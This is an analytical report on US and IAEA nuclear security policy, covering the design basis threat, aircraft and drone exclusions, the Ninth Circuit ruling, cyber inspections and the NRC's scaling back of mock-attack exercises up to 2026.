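Jaczko complained in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's voting record that there were "no publicly available criteria" for choosing the attackers' characteristics. GAO had made the same criticism the year before. Jaczko also wanted a separate rulemaking to define the "enemy of the state" that the 1967 regulation excludes, so that the government could plan how to protect plants from any threat covered by the exclusion. He suggested teams of federal, state and local officers who would train together at nuclear sites, modelled on the rescue teams that search collapsed buildings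 after disasters. The majority adopted none of this in the rule, and it answered the complaint about criteria the same way the NRC had answered GAO.

The commissioners' review also changed how the NRC described the secret details. The staff had assured readers in the draft that the attackers' capabilities were "indeed substantial", but in the published rule the agency says only that it believes they are "appropriate". The published wording tells the public less, but it is more honest because outsiders could not have tested the draft's claim.

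Congress had less access to the details. Section 651 required that it receive two reports a year on force-on-force exercises, one classified and one public. One commenter had asked for an annual report card on each plant. The NRC declined to publish detailed results, which it thought would help attackers, but agreed to state in a public letter whether an exercise at a particular site had produced any findings. GAO's auditors could examine more than Congress saw, as they had for their 2006 report.

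In the lawsuit over the 2007 rule, the challengers objected to the procedure, arguing that the NRC had improperly relied on information it had not shown the public. All three judges rejected this argument. Hall explained that the Atomic Energy Act lets the agency withhold safeguards information and that the law on public rulemaking respects such exemptions. The ruling established that the NRC could keep the figures secret, but not whether the figures were right.

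### Shields against aircraft

In about 820 of the 919 public comments on the proposed rule, commenters asked the NRC to consider the shields in the 2004 petition or a similar barrier. The design, which the petitioners called "beamhenge", consisted of steel beams joined by cables and standing some distance from the important buildings, so that an aircraft would hit the structure first.

In 2005, the staff's draft of the proposed rule said that the NRC intended to deny the petition's request for shields, but Diaz changed "deny" to "defer" in his copy. Commenters later complained that the delay had hidden the agency's position. The timing suggests that Diaz was responding to Congress, which had told the NRC to consider threats from the air nine days before he voted. But the reasons the agency gave in 2007 for rejecting the shields were largely the ones its staff had drafted two years earlier.

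The Nuclear Regulatory Commission first considered whether private guards could defend against an aircraft attack. It concluded that they could not reasonably be expected to, so it left this threat out of the DBT. Stopping an aircraft in flight takes weapons such as ground-based missiles, which belong to the military. Even if a company had them, someone would have to identify the aircraft as hostile and get permission to fire within a very short time, and people living nearby could be hurt.

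The agency then argued that other measures protected the public. Since 2001 the government had reinforced cockpit doors, put more air marshals on flights and improved the screening of passengers and baggage. If an aircraft still got through, the plant had to limit the damage. The February 2002 order required every licensee to plan for losing large areas of the plant to fire or explosion, and to keep or restore cooling for the reactor and its spent fuel with readily available equipment. Inspections in 2002 and 2003 found that plants had interpreted the order very differently. The NRC issued more guidance, inspected every plant again in 2005 and ordered further measures in June 2006.

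Licensees can therefore have duties concerning attackers outside the DBT, but the standard is different. Guards must defeat a ground assault, while operators must cope with the consequences of an aircraft attack. No force-on-force exercise tests whether the operators can do this.

The NRC supported its position with engineering studies of a limited number of plants. It said these had confirmed that a large airliner was unlikely to both damage a reactor core and release enough radioactivity to affect the public. It also said that operators would have time to act if a release occurred. The full studies are secret, and the agency's claim covers only the plants it had analysed.

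### How the commissioners differed

None of the commissioners voted to require shields at existing plants, but they gave different reasons. In comments that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission attached to the voting record, Edward McGaffigan answered a December 2006 letter from four campaign groups, including Public Citizen and the Union of Concerned Scientists. He wrote that in the vast majority of cases an aircraft attack would be no more than "a very expensive industrial accident" with no release of radiation. The military had agreed to warn plants about diverted aircraft, so operators could put the reactor into its safest state before an impact. He wrote that shields would add "almost no additional protection at exorbitant cost".

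Cost must not influence what counts as adequate protection, so it was a legitimate reason to refuse shields only if plants were adequately protected without them. McGaffigan held that they were, and that requiring shields would amount to demanding perfect protection. But his claim that plants were already adequately protected depended on studies that the petitioners could not read.

The groups had also complained about ground assaults. McGaffigan replied that about 8,000 guards protected 64 sites and their defences could cope with more attackers than the DBT assumed. He described the September 11 hijackers as pilots and "thugs armed with box cutters" with no known paramilitary training. He also thought the authorities would probably detect a force of that size while it trained together, much as the staff had argued in 2003.

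Peter Lyons was concerned less about cost than about focusing too narrowly on one threat. He thought that threats would keep changing, and that a regulator which fixed on one kind of attack might waste resources and miss the next. That is a reasonable worry about any DBT, but it is a weaker argument for leaving out aircraft, because terrorists had used them and Congress had specifically asked about them.

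Jaczko accepted the exclusion for existing plants because they had plans to limit the damage, but he wanted two changes to the text. One would have made clear that attackers might use several vehicle bombs. The other would have covered attackers who arrive by air, as the rule covers those who arrive by boat. This is a different problem from an airliner used as a bomb, since guards can fight people who have landed. The final text still mentions only land and water vehicles. Jaczko also argued that any new plant should be able to withstand the crash of a commercial aircraft.

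### The Ninth Circuit's decision

Public Citizen, Mothers for Peace and the State of New York challenged the rule in the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, and California supported them. In July 2009 the court ruled for the NRC. The three judges agreed that the agency could limit the DBT to what private guards can reasonably be expected to defend against, but they split two to one over aircraft.

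Hall, writing for the majority, rejected the challengers' claim that the "reasonable" standard was new. She found that it had guided the NRC since 1977, although the agency had never set it out in one place. She reasoned that an aircraft is a different kind of threat from the attackers in the DBT, because guards can fight people who drive up to a plant but have nobody to fight after a crash. She considered an aircraft more like a missile, a threat the 1967 regulation had left to the military.

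The comparison works better for a vehicle that carries attackers than for one that carries a bomb. A suicide bomber in a truck, like an attacker who crashes an aircraft, does not survive to fight the guards. Plants defend against truck bombs mainly with barriers, which the petitioners also wanted against aircraft. The challengers made this point, citing the barriers that the NRC had required in 1994.

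The majority answered that the NRC had required those barriers as a measure beyond adequate protection, so that requirement did not prove that adequate protection called for barriers against aircraft. The legal basis that the NRC had chosen fifteen years earlier thus helped it win the aircraft case. Hall added in a footnote that aircraft also differ in practice, because there are far fewer of them than trucks or boats and the government monitors the sky in a way that it can't monitor every road.

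The challengers also argued that the NRC could not hand its duty to other agencies. The majority relied on an earlier decision by another appeals court, which had held that leaving a risk to other parts of government "is not equivalent to ignoring the risk". The majority found it plausible that those agencies would prevent most attacks and that the measures at the plants would limit the harm from the rest. It also found no basis in the record for the claim that cost had influenced the NRC. That last finding is slightly too strong, given what McGaffigan had written about the price of shields, but he considered shields to go beyond adequate protection, where the law allows the NRC to consider cost.

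Judge Sidney Thomas dissented on aircraft. He accepted that courts should defer to an agency that weighs conflicting evidence, but he saw no sign that the NRC had done so. According to public studies in the record, some of which the NRC had commissioned, some plants might not withstand an airliner's impact. The NRC had not rebutted or even mentioned these studies. It relied on its own secret ones, which it had not offered to the judges for private review, even in redacted form. Thomas wrote that the court "must accept on faith" that the secret studies supported the agency. He also asked why the NRC considered truck bombs a threat but not airliners.

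Thomas made the stronger argument about evidence. The NRC may well have been right, since its studies were newer and more detailed than those in the record, some of which dated from the 1970s and 1980s. But judges can read secret documents in private, and letting them do so would have placed little burden on the agency. The majority did not need to decide whether the plants were safe, because under the standard it applied, it could overturn the rule only if the NRC's reasoning was arbitrary. It quoted the earlier decision's remark that the agency's conclusion could stand "right or wrong". The court settled who had the authority to leave aircraft out of the DBT without independently confirming the studies on which the NRC relied.

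### A rule for new reactors

The NRC dealt with new reactors separately. In October 2007 it proposed that their designers rigorously assess features that could avoid or limit the effects of an aircraft crash with less reliance on action by operators. It announced the final rule, 10 CFR 50.150, in February 2009. Hall notes that the rule requires applicants for new power reactors to assess how well their designs would avoid or mitigate the impact of a large commercial aircraft.

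The NRC did not add aircraft to the DBT. It maintained that preventing an aircraft attack was the federal government's job, and described its rule for new designs as providing a safety margin "far beyond" what adequate protection required. That description helps explain why the rule covered only new designs. To apply it to existing plants on the same basis, the NRC would have had to pass the cost test in the backfit rule, and thickening a wall or moving a pump is much cheaper at the design stage than in a finished building.

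During the rulemaking, one commenter had worried that old and new reactors on the same site might face different DBTs, and the NRC gave an assurance that they would not. Guards at such a site must defeat the same attackers at both reactors, but the 2009 rule required only the new reactor's designer to assess an airliner crash.

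## The IAEA's procedure for setting and reviewing a threat, 1999 to today

The NRC refused to publish criteria for choosing its assumed attackers. The IAEA, which advises countries but does not license reactors, published a full procedure for making that choice in May 2009 and a revised version in May 2021. The procedure covers who should take part, the order in which they should make decisions, and which events should prompt a review. No country has to follow it, and it leaves the hardest decisions to national officials.

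### What binds a country

The IAEA has issued recommendations on physical protection since 1972, and since 1975 as INFCIRC/225. The DBT first appeared in the fourth revision, in 1999, according to *Developments in the IAEA's Nuclear Security Series and Physical Protection Guidance Document* (Everton, Bayer and Carlson, 2010). Experts then drew twelve basic principles from that revision, and in 2005 the parties to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material added them to the treaty by amendment. The original treaty dealt mainly with international transport. The amendment, in force since 2016, also covers material in use and storage within a country and the sabotage of nuclear facilities.

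| Document | What it added on the threat | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| INFCIRC/225, Revision 4 (1999) | The DBT | Advice |
| Amendment to the convention (2005) | Protection based on a current evaluation of the threat | Binding on countries that joined it |
| First DBT guide (2009) | A procedure for writing, using and reviewing a DBT | Advice |
| INFCIRC/225, Revision 5 (2011) | The option of using a threat assessment without a DBT | Advice |
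| Current DBT guide (2021) | More on computer attacks; a suggested review interval | Advice |

The binding text on threat is a single sentence in Centre for International Law's *2005 Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* (2005), under which a country's protection "should be based on the State's current evaluation of the threat". Countries must apply this and the other principles "insofar as is reasonable and practicable". The principle does not mention a DBT, and "current" is its only word about timing. The treaty sets no age limit for a threat assessment, though a country that relied on a ten-year-old one would have trouble defending it as current.

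The IAEA's advice can become binding through trade. Every Australian agreement to supply uranium requires both sides to apply INFCIRC/225 to the material, and the United States and Canada have similar agreements. A few also let the parties check that this is done. For example, under a US-India arrangement on reprocessing spent fuel, visitors can observe a plant's perimeter and entry points, see its central alarm station and agree on a confidential report.

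Lackner (2025), in *Recommendations for the ongoing revision of IAEA NSS No 13*, notes that some of these agreements require the parties to follow every future revision of INFCIRC/225, while many others specify a particular revision. A new revision can therefore change some countries' duties but not others'.

### From intelligence to a list of attackers

Under the 2021 procedure, a government first assigns roles. The intelligence services, police, armed forces, computer security centres and nuclear regulator may all have something to contribute. The IAEA's *Development, Use and Maintenance of the Design Basis Threat* (2009), the first version of the guide, explains most clearly why so many are involved. Intelligence analysts may know little about nuclear facilities, and regulators may never have assessed a threat.

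Operators also contribute by reporting local threats and past incidents and, if the regulator asks, explaining what a proposed DBT would cost and how it would affect operations and safety. The NRC asked American companies much the same questions in 2003. The IAEA considers such questions normal, but its procedure leaves cost until after officials have recorded the threat assessment. GAO wanted the NRC to separate threat assessment from cost in a similar way, but it also wanted different staff to do the two jobs, which the IAEA does not ask for.

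The threat assessment draws on several kinds of source, including attacks on other critical infrastructure and capabilities that nobody has yet demonstrated. Agencies that supply information should state how confident they are in it. For each possible attacker, analysts then consider at least 20 characteristics, up from 15 in 2009. Some, such as numbers, weapons and willingness to die, also appear in the American DBT. Others concern preparation, such as funding, local sympathisers and the ability to plan a diversion. The assessment does not describe particular attacks, which operators or regulators work out later.

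Next, officials screen the attackers on the list:

1. Could this attacker cause consequences that the country considers unacceptable? If not, officials may drop the attacker, though they may not count existing defences as a reason.
2. Does the attacker have a motive or an intention to do so? If neither, officials may again drop the attacker, but the IAEA urges caution when the attacker is highly capable, because evidence about motives is often weak.

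They should write down the reason for every exclusion and reconsider the exclusion if new information undermines that reason. This would have helped in 2003, when the NRC's commissioners removed two weapons and the memorandum recording their decision included no reason.

Officials then group the remaining attackers into types, such as terrorists and criminals, and describe each type. They should not simply combine the most dangerous features of every group. Suppose one known group has a dozen gunmen with no technical training, and another consists of two engineers with a friend inside the plant. Combining them would produce a dozen gunmen with engineering knowledge and inside help. Such a group may not exist, and a plant could spend a great deal preparing for it. Separate groups might still cooperate, so the IAEA asks the people who later write attack scenarios to consider that possibility.

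### Caution, cost and the operator's limit

Officials consider policy only at this stage. They allow for gaps in the intelligence, and may also assume stronger attackers so that defences stay effective as the threat grows. When they weigh costs against benefits, they may consider how well the country protects chemicals or explosives that could do similar harm. For a new facility, the IAEA suggests considering a stronger attacker than the current assessment supports, since later upgrades may be expensive.

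In its 2009 guide, the IAEA warned officials not to understate the threat because of cost. Cost could instead affect how a country countered a threat, and whether the state or the operator did so. The 2021 version omits this warning, and the IAEA's *Document Preparation Profile (DPP)* (2016), which gives the reasons for revising the guide, does not mention removing it. Even in 2009 the IAEA accepted that weighing costs against benefits would probably lower the attackers' assumed capabilities, so the removal changed the guidance less than it might appear. But an official could have quoted the warning to oppose a DBT fitted to a budget, as DOE's reportedly was in 2005.

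After adjusting the DBT for policy, officials tailor it to the location, design and local threats of particular facilities. Other authorities and affected parties then comment, and the authority in charge makes the final decision. The 2009 procedure had no separate step for tailoring the DBT to facilities.

The two versions also differ on attackers above the DBT. The 2009 version made the operator mainly responsible for threats up to the DBT, and the state mainly responsible from there up to a second level, the greatest threat against which the state would reasonably ensure protection. Above that level, nobody set resources aside, and the state relied on whatever protection its existing measures gave. The 2021 version drops the second level and makes the state mainly responsible for everything above the DBT.

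The newer arrangement is simpler and makes someone responsible for countering every attacker. But no government can prepare for every possible attack, so in practice there is still an upper limit. The older version was more explicit about this limit and required officials to set it. It also required them to identify the threats left out of the DBT that the state would have to counter, so that these were not forgotten.

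### When the operator never sees the threat

Writing and using a DBT takes skill and money, and many sites hold material that could do much less harm than a reactor. For these sites, a country can write a representative threat statement, which describes attackers more generally. The steps are similar but less rigorous, and they often involve fewer organisations. The statement does not cover the features of any particular site. In 2009 the IAEA called it an "alternative threat statement".

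Operators receive the DBT, while the regulator typically keeps the representative threat statement and uses it to write a list of required measures. For example, a regulator could write one statement for powerful radioactive sources in general and require the same measures of every company that uses them.

The IAEA still advises considering a DBT for less dangerous material in three cases: a known attacker intends to strike, a highly capable attacker has unknown intentions, or the threat assessment is too uncertain. The third case is perhaps surprising, since a DBT requires more detail about attackers. The IAEA's reason is that a DBT gives greater assurance, which a country needs more when it knows little about its attackers.

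The choice affects how soon an operator can respond when the threat changes. An operator with a DBT can start redesigning its defences as soon as it receives a new one, while an operator with a list of required measures waits for the regulator to write new attack scenarios and turn them into requirements. In the meantime, the site may comply fully with measures that would no longer stop the attackers they were designed to stop, and the operator may have no way to notice because it has not seen the threat statement.

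### Keeping the threat current

The 2021 guide suggests, only as an example, a review every 12 to 18 months. In 2009 the IAEA told each country to choose its own interval based on its laws, its resources, the stability of the threat and the margin of caution already built into its DBT. This flexibility is sensible because a DBT with a generous margin can last longer between reviews. But a suggested figure makes delay easier to see, and a regulator that had not held a review for three years would have to explain why. Each scheduled review repeats the process used for the original assessment.

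Some events may justify an earlier review:

- an attack or other event, in any country and not necessarily involving nuclear material, that changes the threat or how people see it;
- a change in law, policy or international arrangements that affects the duties of authorities or operators;
- a change at a facility that alters the possible consequences, such as the use of more highly enriched uranium;
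- a proposal from an authority, an operator or an organisation that gives technical or scientific support.

The first is broader than the evidence the NRC wanted in 1991, when it cited the lack of attacks on nuclear sites as one reason for leaving out truck bombs. The third can also lead to a weaker DBT. In 2021 the IAEA added examples of actions that reduce the danger, such as returning highly enriched uranium to the country that supplied it.

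The fourth has become narrower. In 2009 the IAEA referred to a proposal from any "interested party", which could have included a campaign group like the Committee to Bridge the Gap. The 2021 list names operators, who have to pay for a stronger DBT, but not the people who live near their plants. The list is not exhaustive, so a government may still listen to campaign groups.

A review does not have to lead to a revision. The IAEA advises revising a DBT after "substantial and fundamental changes" in the threat assessment, but it does not define that phrase. If officials compare each assessment only with the previous year's, they may miss a large change that has built up gradually since they wrote the DBT. They could avoid this by comparing each new assessment with the one behind the current DBT, but the IAEA does not specify which comparison to use.

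The operator plans its defences against a new DBT, and the regulator evaluates the plan. In 2009 the IAEA recommended checking existing protection against every updated DBT. The 2021 chapter on maintenance omits this advice, although the regulator's listed tasks still include ensuring that operators review their security and revise it as necessary.

Neither version sets a deadline for sites to protect against a revised threat, or specifies whether they may keep operating until they do. For an existing site, these are probably the most important questions about a revision. The NRC gave its licensees eighteen months and let them operate in the meantime, while DOE gave its sites more than three years. Another country could follow the IAEA's procedure and choose a very different period.

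### Measures for the meantime

A full reassessment takes time, and an attacker may acquire a new capability between reviews. The IAEA therefore recommends a separate process for urgent threats, with a way for authorities to share threat information quickly with each other and with operators. An operator that hears of a new threat informally should tell the regulator, so that officials can judge whether the report is credible and how quickly to act.

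Countries can also define levels of alert in advance, each with its own extra security measures. When the threat rises, the government announces a level and operators carry out the measures for it. This could prevent some of the confusion that followed the September 11 attacks, when licensees interpreted the NRC's advice differently.

Preparation of this kind works best when the threat grows as officials expected. More patrols and vehicle searches help against a larger group of attackers, but they may do nothing about a new kind of tool. Extra measures can also wear people out, as DOE found when its guards worked long overtime after 2001. The 2021 guide does not specify how long the measures should last or what must be in place before an operator may drop them. The NRC's 2003 order is a better model here because it kept the interim measures in force until each licensee had carried out its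 new plans.

### Computer attackers

Computer security changed more than any other subject between the two versions. In 2009 the IAEA listed "cyber" skills as one of 15 attacker characteristics, with a line of examples. In its 2016 plan for the revision, it concluded that this was not enough guidance. INFCIRC/225 already advised countries to protect computer systems in line with their threat assessment or DBT, but officials had little help in describing a computer attacker. Member states had confirmed this problem at a meeting in February 2016.

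The 2021 version covers several kinds of attack that the first did not discuss:

- blended attacks, such as an armed intrusion by people with electronically falsified passes;
- malicious software that reaches a site through its suppliers;
- patient attackers who work in several stages over a long period;
- insiders who misuse their access to computer systems, including outside contractors.

The IAEA thinks a computer attack alone is very unlikely to be enough to steal nuclear material. The greater danger is that it disables an alarm or slows the guards' response while other attackers enter. Such an attack could lower the chance of detection in the calculation used to rate a plant's defences, even with no change to the fences or sensors.

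The guide ends with a model DBT, a form with blanks for armed and unarmed attackers. Officials enter a number for the size of the group and a type and quantity for its explosives. For computer attackers, they choose from descriptions such as "standard software tools" or "own developed tools". These descriptions are much better than a single line about skills, but less precise than the entries for physical attacks. An attacker who can write new software might be one talented student or a large professional team, so a regulator could face a much stronger computer attacker without having to change any entry on the form.

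The improvement also took a long time. The IAEA planned to publish the new guide at the end of 2018, but it appeared in 2021, twelve years after the first. The agency works by consensus, and all member states have 120 days to comment on a draft.

The revision of INFCIRC/225 is moving even more slowly. Lackner, of the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, found that Revision 5 refers to cyber attack in only two places. The IAEA began reviewing Revision 5 in 2019, and member states agreed in 2024 to revise it. Work was still under way in March 2026, when the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, published *Modernizing IAEA Recommendations for a Changing Security Landscape* (2026). A month later, a training school that the IAEA ran with a physics institute still had Revision 5 on its timetable (ICTP, 2026).

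Some experts have wanted a more extensive update that draws on commitments countries made at summits between 2010 and 2016. Lackner prefers a limited one, partly because countries can adopt a few changes faster than many. The new text will also have to last at least ten years, and nobody can predict which technologies will matter most by then. She therefore recommends broad wording about new threats, with the details in lower-level guides that the IAEA updates more often. This seems the right division for a document that changes rarely. But it works only if the IAEA keeps the guides up to date, and it took twelve years to update the one on DBTs.

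### When attackers are willing to die

One change in INFCIRC/225 shows how a revised view of attackers can affect the protection required for the same material. The IAEA sorts nuclear material into three categories, and Category I requires the strictest protection. Since 1977, countries have been able to place highly radioactive material, such as spent fuel, one category lower than its contents would otherwise require. The radiation partly protects the material because it would incapacitate a thief.

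That argument assumes that the radiation would stop the thief in time, or that fear of it would deter the attempt. In Revision 5 the IAEA kept the rule but added that a country should think carefully before lowering the category because of radiation if its threat assessment or DBT includes attackers who are willing to die. A site may therefore need the protection of a higher category even if its fuel is as radioactive as before and its fences are as strong.

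Everton and colleagues thought that considering attackers willing to die could affect security systems more than anything else in the new revision. They expected that many sites already planned for such attackers but that others might need significant changes. Each country still had to judge whether its own threat included them, so two countries with identical fuel could protect it differently and both follow the recommendation.

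### What the IAEA cannot check

The IAEA advises countries to protect a DBT as sensitive information, and its procedure does not require them to show the document to the agency. The agency does not approve national DBTs or decide whether a country has assumed a strong enough attacker, but it does offer help. When the IAEA announced the 2021 guide, Kristof Horvath, head of its Nuclear Material Security Unit, said the new method would let the agency tailor its assistance to each country's needs. The agency also sends review missions, but only to countries that ask for them, so a country that has neglected its DBT can avoid a review.

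Outsiders know even less. In its survey, Hiroshima for Peace judged how far countries had applied Revision 5 partly from their own official statements at international meetings. Such statements can show that a government claims to follow the recommendations, but not how many attackers it assumes or when it last reconsidered the number. Many national regulators told people in Lackner's field that they follow the spirit of INFCIRC/225 but not every word.

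Under the 2005 amendment, a country that knows of a credible threat to sabotage a nuclear facility in another country must decide on appropriate steps to inform that country as soon as possible. The warning could prompt an early review of the DBT there, but the country that received it would still decide whether to hold one and whether to revise the DBT afterwards.

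## The same written threat with changing duties and tests, 2009 to 2026

A regulator can change what a plant must do about attackers without changing its description of them. The public wording of the American DBT has not changed since 2007. Since then, the NRC has set detailed requirements for computer security, decided against requiring plants to defend against drones, and voted to stop running the mock attacks that test the guards. In June 2026 it proposed changing the harm that the guards must prevent.

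### From "a cyber attack" to 147 controls

The NRC added "a cyber attack" to both DBTs in 2007 without describing one. In 2009 it set out the duties in a separate regulation, 10 CFR 73.54. Each power plant must provide high assurance that it adequately protects the digital systems it uses for safety, security and emergency preparedness. The licensee writes a cybersecurity plan, which the NRC approves, and can base it on either of two guides. Each guide contains 147 security controls, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Cybersecurity Inspection Program* (2026). Of the 55 operating plants, 54 used the guide that NEI wrote and the NRC endorsed.

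The controls took years to put in place, and the NRC did not finish checking the complete programmes until 2021, twelve years after the rule. It made cyber inspections a routine part of its oversight in 2022, and from then until September 2025 its inspectors recorded 339 deficiencies involving 73 different controls. In 2025 computer security accounted for 41 of the 61 security findings at power plants, according to the NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors*. The NRC rated 59 of the 61 as very low in significance. It expects cyber findings to fall as the plants' programmes mature, and the Inspector General's auditors noted that the decline had already begun.

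The auditors called the inspection programme "fundamentally robust and adaptive", defining a robust programme as one with qualified inspectors, efficient processes and enough resources. They were judging the inspections, so their praise does not show that any plant could withstand an attack. Some of their own findings are also in tension with that assessment. The NRC had 24 qualified cyber inspectors, who averaged about three years' experience, and eight had less than one year. A contractor was supposed to train them quarterly, but the NRC had not asked it to develop the sessions.

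The most important finding was that the guides list the controls but give little detail on how thoroughly a licensee must apply each one or how an inspector should judge it. Licensees told the auditors that many inspection findings came from unclear guidance and inspectors' own interpretations. Licensees have an interest in saying this, but the auditors also watched an inspection where the inspectors and the licensee disagreed about how to evaluate particular controls, and inspectors also wanted more examples. After each inspection, NRC staff from different regions discuss the findings and can change them, but the inspection procedure does not explain this to licensees.

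A plant could therefore pass one inspection and fail the next with the same computers and the same DBT. The 339 deficiencies are also a poor measure of how exposed the plants are, because an unknown share of them may be disagreements about what the rule requires.

In 2026 the NRC moved these inspections from every two years to every three, which cuts the yearly number from 27 to 19. It also reduced the outside experts on each team from two to one. NRC staff acknowledged in *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) that the agency might take longer to notice deficiencies that licensees had not found themselves. Such a delay matters more for computers than for fences, because attackers' software can change a great deal in three years. Lyman lists AI-enhanced cyber attacks among the technologies that are making the threat worse.

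### Why the NRC left drones out

The NRC's staff use a five-step process to decide whether a new weapon or tactic belongs in the DBT. The NRC's *Executive Summary for “Technical Analysis of Unmanned Aerial Vehicles”*, which the agency released in October 2019, sets out the steps:

1. The staff screen intelligence reports as a matter of routine.
2. They analyse the new weapon or tactic in more depth and report to the commissioners.
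3. They ask other government agencies for information.
4. They study how attackers could use it against American nuclear facilities.
5. If the commissioners tell them to go on, they collect the views of interested parties, and the commissioners decide whether to add it to the DBT.

The staff began assessing drones in 2017 and stopped after the fourth step. They concluded that power plants and the most sensitive fuel plants had no "risk-significant vulnerabilities" that drones could be used to exploit for radiological sabotage or theft of nuclear material. They added that attackers would learn no more from drone video than from the knowledgeable insider already in the DBT. The NRC therefore never reached the step of collecting outside views on adding drones.

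The Union of Concerned Scientists responded within days with *NRC Decision Leaves U.S. Nuclear Plants Vulnerable to Terrorist Drones* (2019). The group accepted that a small drone was unlikely to do major damage by itself, but argued that drones could help attackers on the ground by carrying equipment, distracting the guards and showing the site from above during the assault. The last point is a good reply to the comparison with an insider, because hearing the guards' plan from an insider beforehand is different from watching what the guards actually do.

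Henry Sokolski, a former Pentagon official who runs a non-profit on nuclear proliferation, raised another objection in a memo to Donald Trump. Sokolski (2025) complained that the NRC had played down nearly 60 drone flights over plants and had relied on a study of "commercially available" drones. The NRC (2020), which carried out the study with Sandia, had described it the same way. Limiting the study to these drones was reasonable at the time, since most groups would buy a drone rather than build one. But the drones on sale improve every year, so a finding from 2019 needs regular checking, unlike a finding about concrete barriers. The NRC did promise to keep monitoring the technology.

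The NRC also used reasoning that the IAEA warns against when it left drones out of its DBT on the grounds that existing plants had no important weakness to them. This lack of weakness may not last if a licensee changes its defences. DOE, by contrast, added a drone scenario to its own DBT in 2020. Many of DOE's sites hold material that is more attractive to thieves, which may justify part of the difference, but the NRC's decision also covered fuel plants with weapons-usable uranium.

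Adding drones to the DBT would have raised a legal problem too. The NRC's *Drones and Nuclear Power Plant Security* (2025) explains that guards at power plants have no authority to shoot down or intercept a drone. In December 2025 Congress created a way for state and local police to gain powers to track, seize and destroy dangerous drones, according to *SAFER SKIES Act Expands Domestic Counter-Drone Authority*, a summary by the law firm Woods Rogers. Private guards are not police, so the new powers do little to expand what the NRC can reasonably expect of them. A licensee could still install equipment to detect drones, or move people and equipment under cover.

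Since 2024 licensees have had to report drones they see over their sites. Moltzen (2026), in *NRC Records*, counted 67 reports from 28 sites between February 2024 and March 2026. Almost half came within about eight weeks in the winter of 2024 to 2025. None of the records identifies who was flying the drone, and the NRC closed every case as unresolved. The reports show that the authorities often cannot tell a hobbyist from a person studying the site. They do not show that anyone was planning an attack, and because the duty to report was new, they cannot show whether flights were becoming more common. The NRC now requires licensees to notice and report drones, but has not required them to defend against drones.

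### High assurance and reasonable assurance

The regulation for power plants requires a licensee to protect the plant with "high assurance", while the NRC's rules on accidents require "reasonable assurance". In October 2016, in a decision about force-on-force exercises, the commissioners determined that the phrases were functionally equivalent. They added that the agency should not apply its security regulations with a "zero risk" mentality.

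The NRC left the regulations unchanged. For the next ten years, their wording sounded stricter than the standard the NRC said it was applying. In June, the NRC (2026) proposed writing "reasonable assurance" into six provisions, including the cyber rule and the main security rule for power plants.

There is a fair argument for treating the phrases alike. The law requires adequate protection, which the D.C. Circuit held in 1987 does not mean zero risk, and a release of radiation does the same harm whether an accident or an attacker causes it. But safety judgments can draw on failure data for parts such as valves, while no such data exist for terrorist attacks, and an attacker looks for the weakest part of the plant. The same word may therefore cover much more uncertainty in security than in safety, which is perhaps why the older rules required more.

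Nobody outside the NRC can tell how much changed in 2016, because neither phrase has a public number. The commissioners may have lowered the required confidence, or they may only have described what inspectors were already doing. Either way, a licensee that thinks an inspector is asking for too much can now cite the commissioners' decision.

### Mock attacks since 2004

Congress required force-on-force exercises by law in 2005. At least once every three years, the NRC must evaluate the security of each site it selects for the programme, using exercises that simulate the DBT "to the maximum extent practicable". It must also mitigate any conflict of interest that could influence the results.

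In 2025 each inspection had two phases. In the first phase, NRC inspectors walked around the site, noted how many defenders it had and where they stood, and played through attacks on a model of the plant. They then wrote scenarios aimed at possible weak points, with help from serving members of the US Special Operations Command. In the second phase, a mock attacking force tried to reach a target set and simulate destroying it. Electronic equipment took the place of weapons and explosives. One group of guards took part in the exercise while another kept protecting the plant.

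The NRC sorted the results into four groups. The numbers below cover 17 power plants and one fuel plant.

| Result | Meaning | Exercises in 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Effective | The guards carried out their strategy successfully | 30 |
| Marginal | The guards saved the target set as a whole, but the attackers first "destroyed" part of it | 1 |
| Ineffective | The guards did not show that their strategy worked | 2 |
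| Indeterminate | Something artificial distorted the exercise too much to judge it | 0 |

The NRC has recorded between zero and two ineffective exercises a year since 2018, eight in all. Lyman estimates that 5 to 10 percent of plants still fail each year. That is consistent with the NRC's figures if he means the plants tested that year, since one failure among the about 18 sites tested is between 5 and 6 percent. He agrees that performance has improved greatly since the 1990s, when nearly half of the plants failed.

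All eight exercises took place at sites whose security plans the NRC had approved, so the programme was still finding problems that a paper review had missed. The NRC treated each ineffective exercise as a finding of very low significance, which the licensee had to correct.

The NRC had already been reducing its role in the exercises. In 2018 the commissioners asked for a plan to replace one of the two NRC-led exercises in each inspection with closer observation of a licensee-run exercise. They approved the plan in May 2024. The staff put it into effect on 1 January 2026, and three months later the commissioners went further in reducing the NRC's role.

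### The April 2026 vote

On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale, including security changes to "reduce unnecessary burdens and be responsive to credible risks". The staff responded in February 2026 with recommendations that would cut security inspections at a typical plant from 287 hours a year to between 149 and 170. The commissioners replied in the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026), a memorandum dated 2 April.

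| Issue | Staff's recommendation | Commissioners' decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NRC-led exercises in each three-year inspection | Two | One, ending after the 2026 to 2028 cycle |
| Exercises run by the licensee | Stop observing them | Keep observing one, which becomes the only exercise the NRC attends after 2028 |
| Who writes the scenario | The licensee, if it wishes, with NRC approval | Accepted |
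| Labels such as "effective" and "ineffective" | Drop them | Accepted |

The staff wanted two exercises because a single one may end quickly or test only one line of attack. If a plant's guards would lose one attack in five, a single exercise has a 20 percent chance of exposing this, and two independent exercises have a 36 percent chance. Neither chance is high, but the second exercise costs relatively little once the mock attackers and their equipment are on site. Some in the industry had objected that two NRC-led exercises would mean more oversight than the existing plan. Lyman writes that the commissioners granted NEI's request to end NRC-led exercises even though the staff had not offered that option. The staff paper supports his account, since the staff wanted the NRC to keep its own exercises and stop observing the licensees'.

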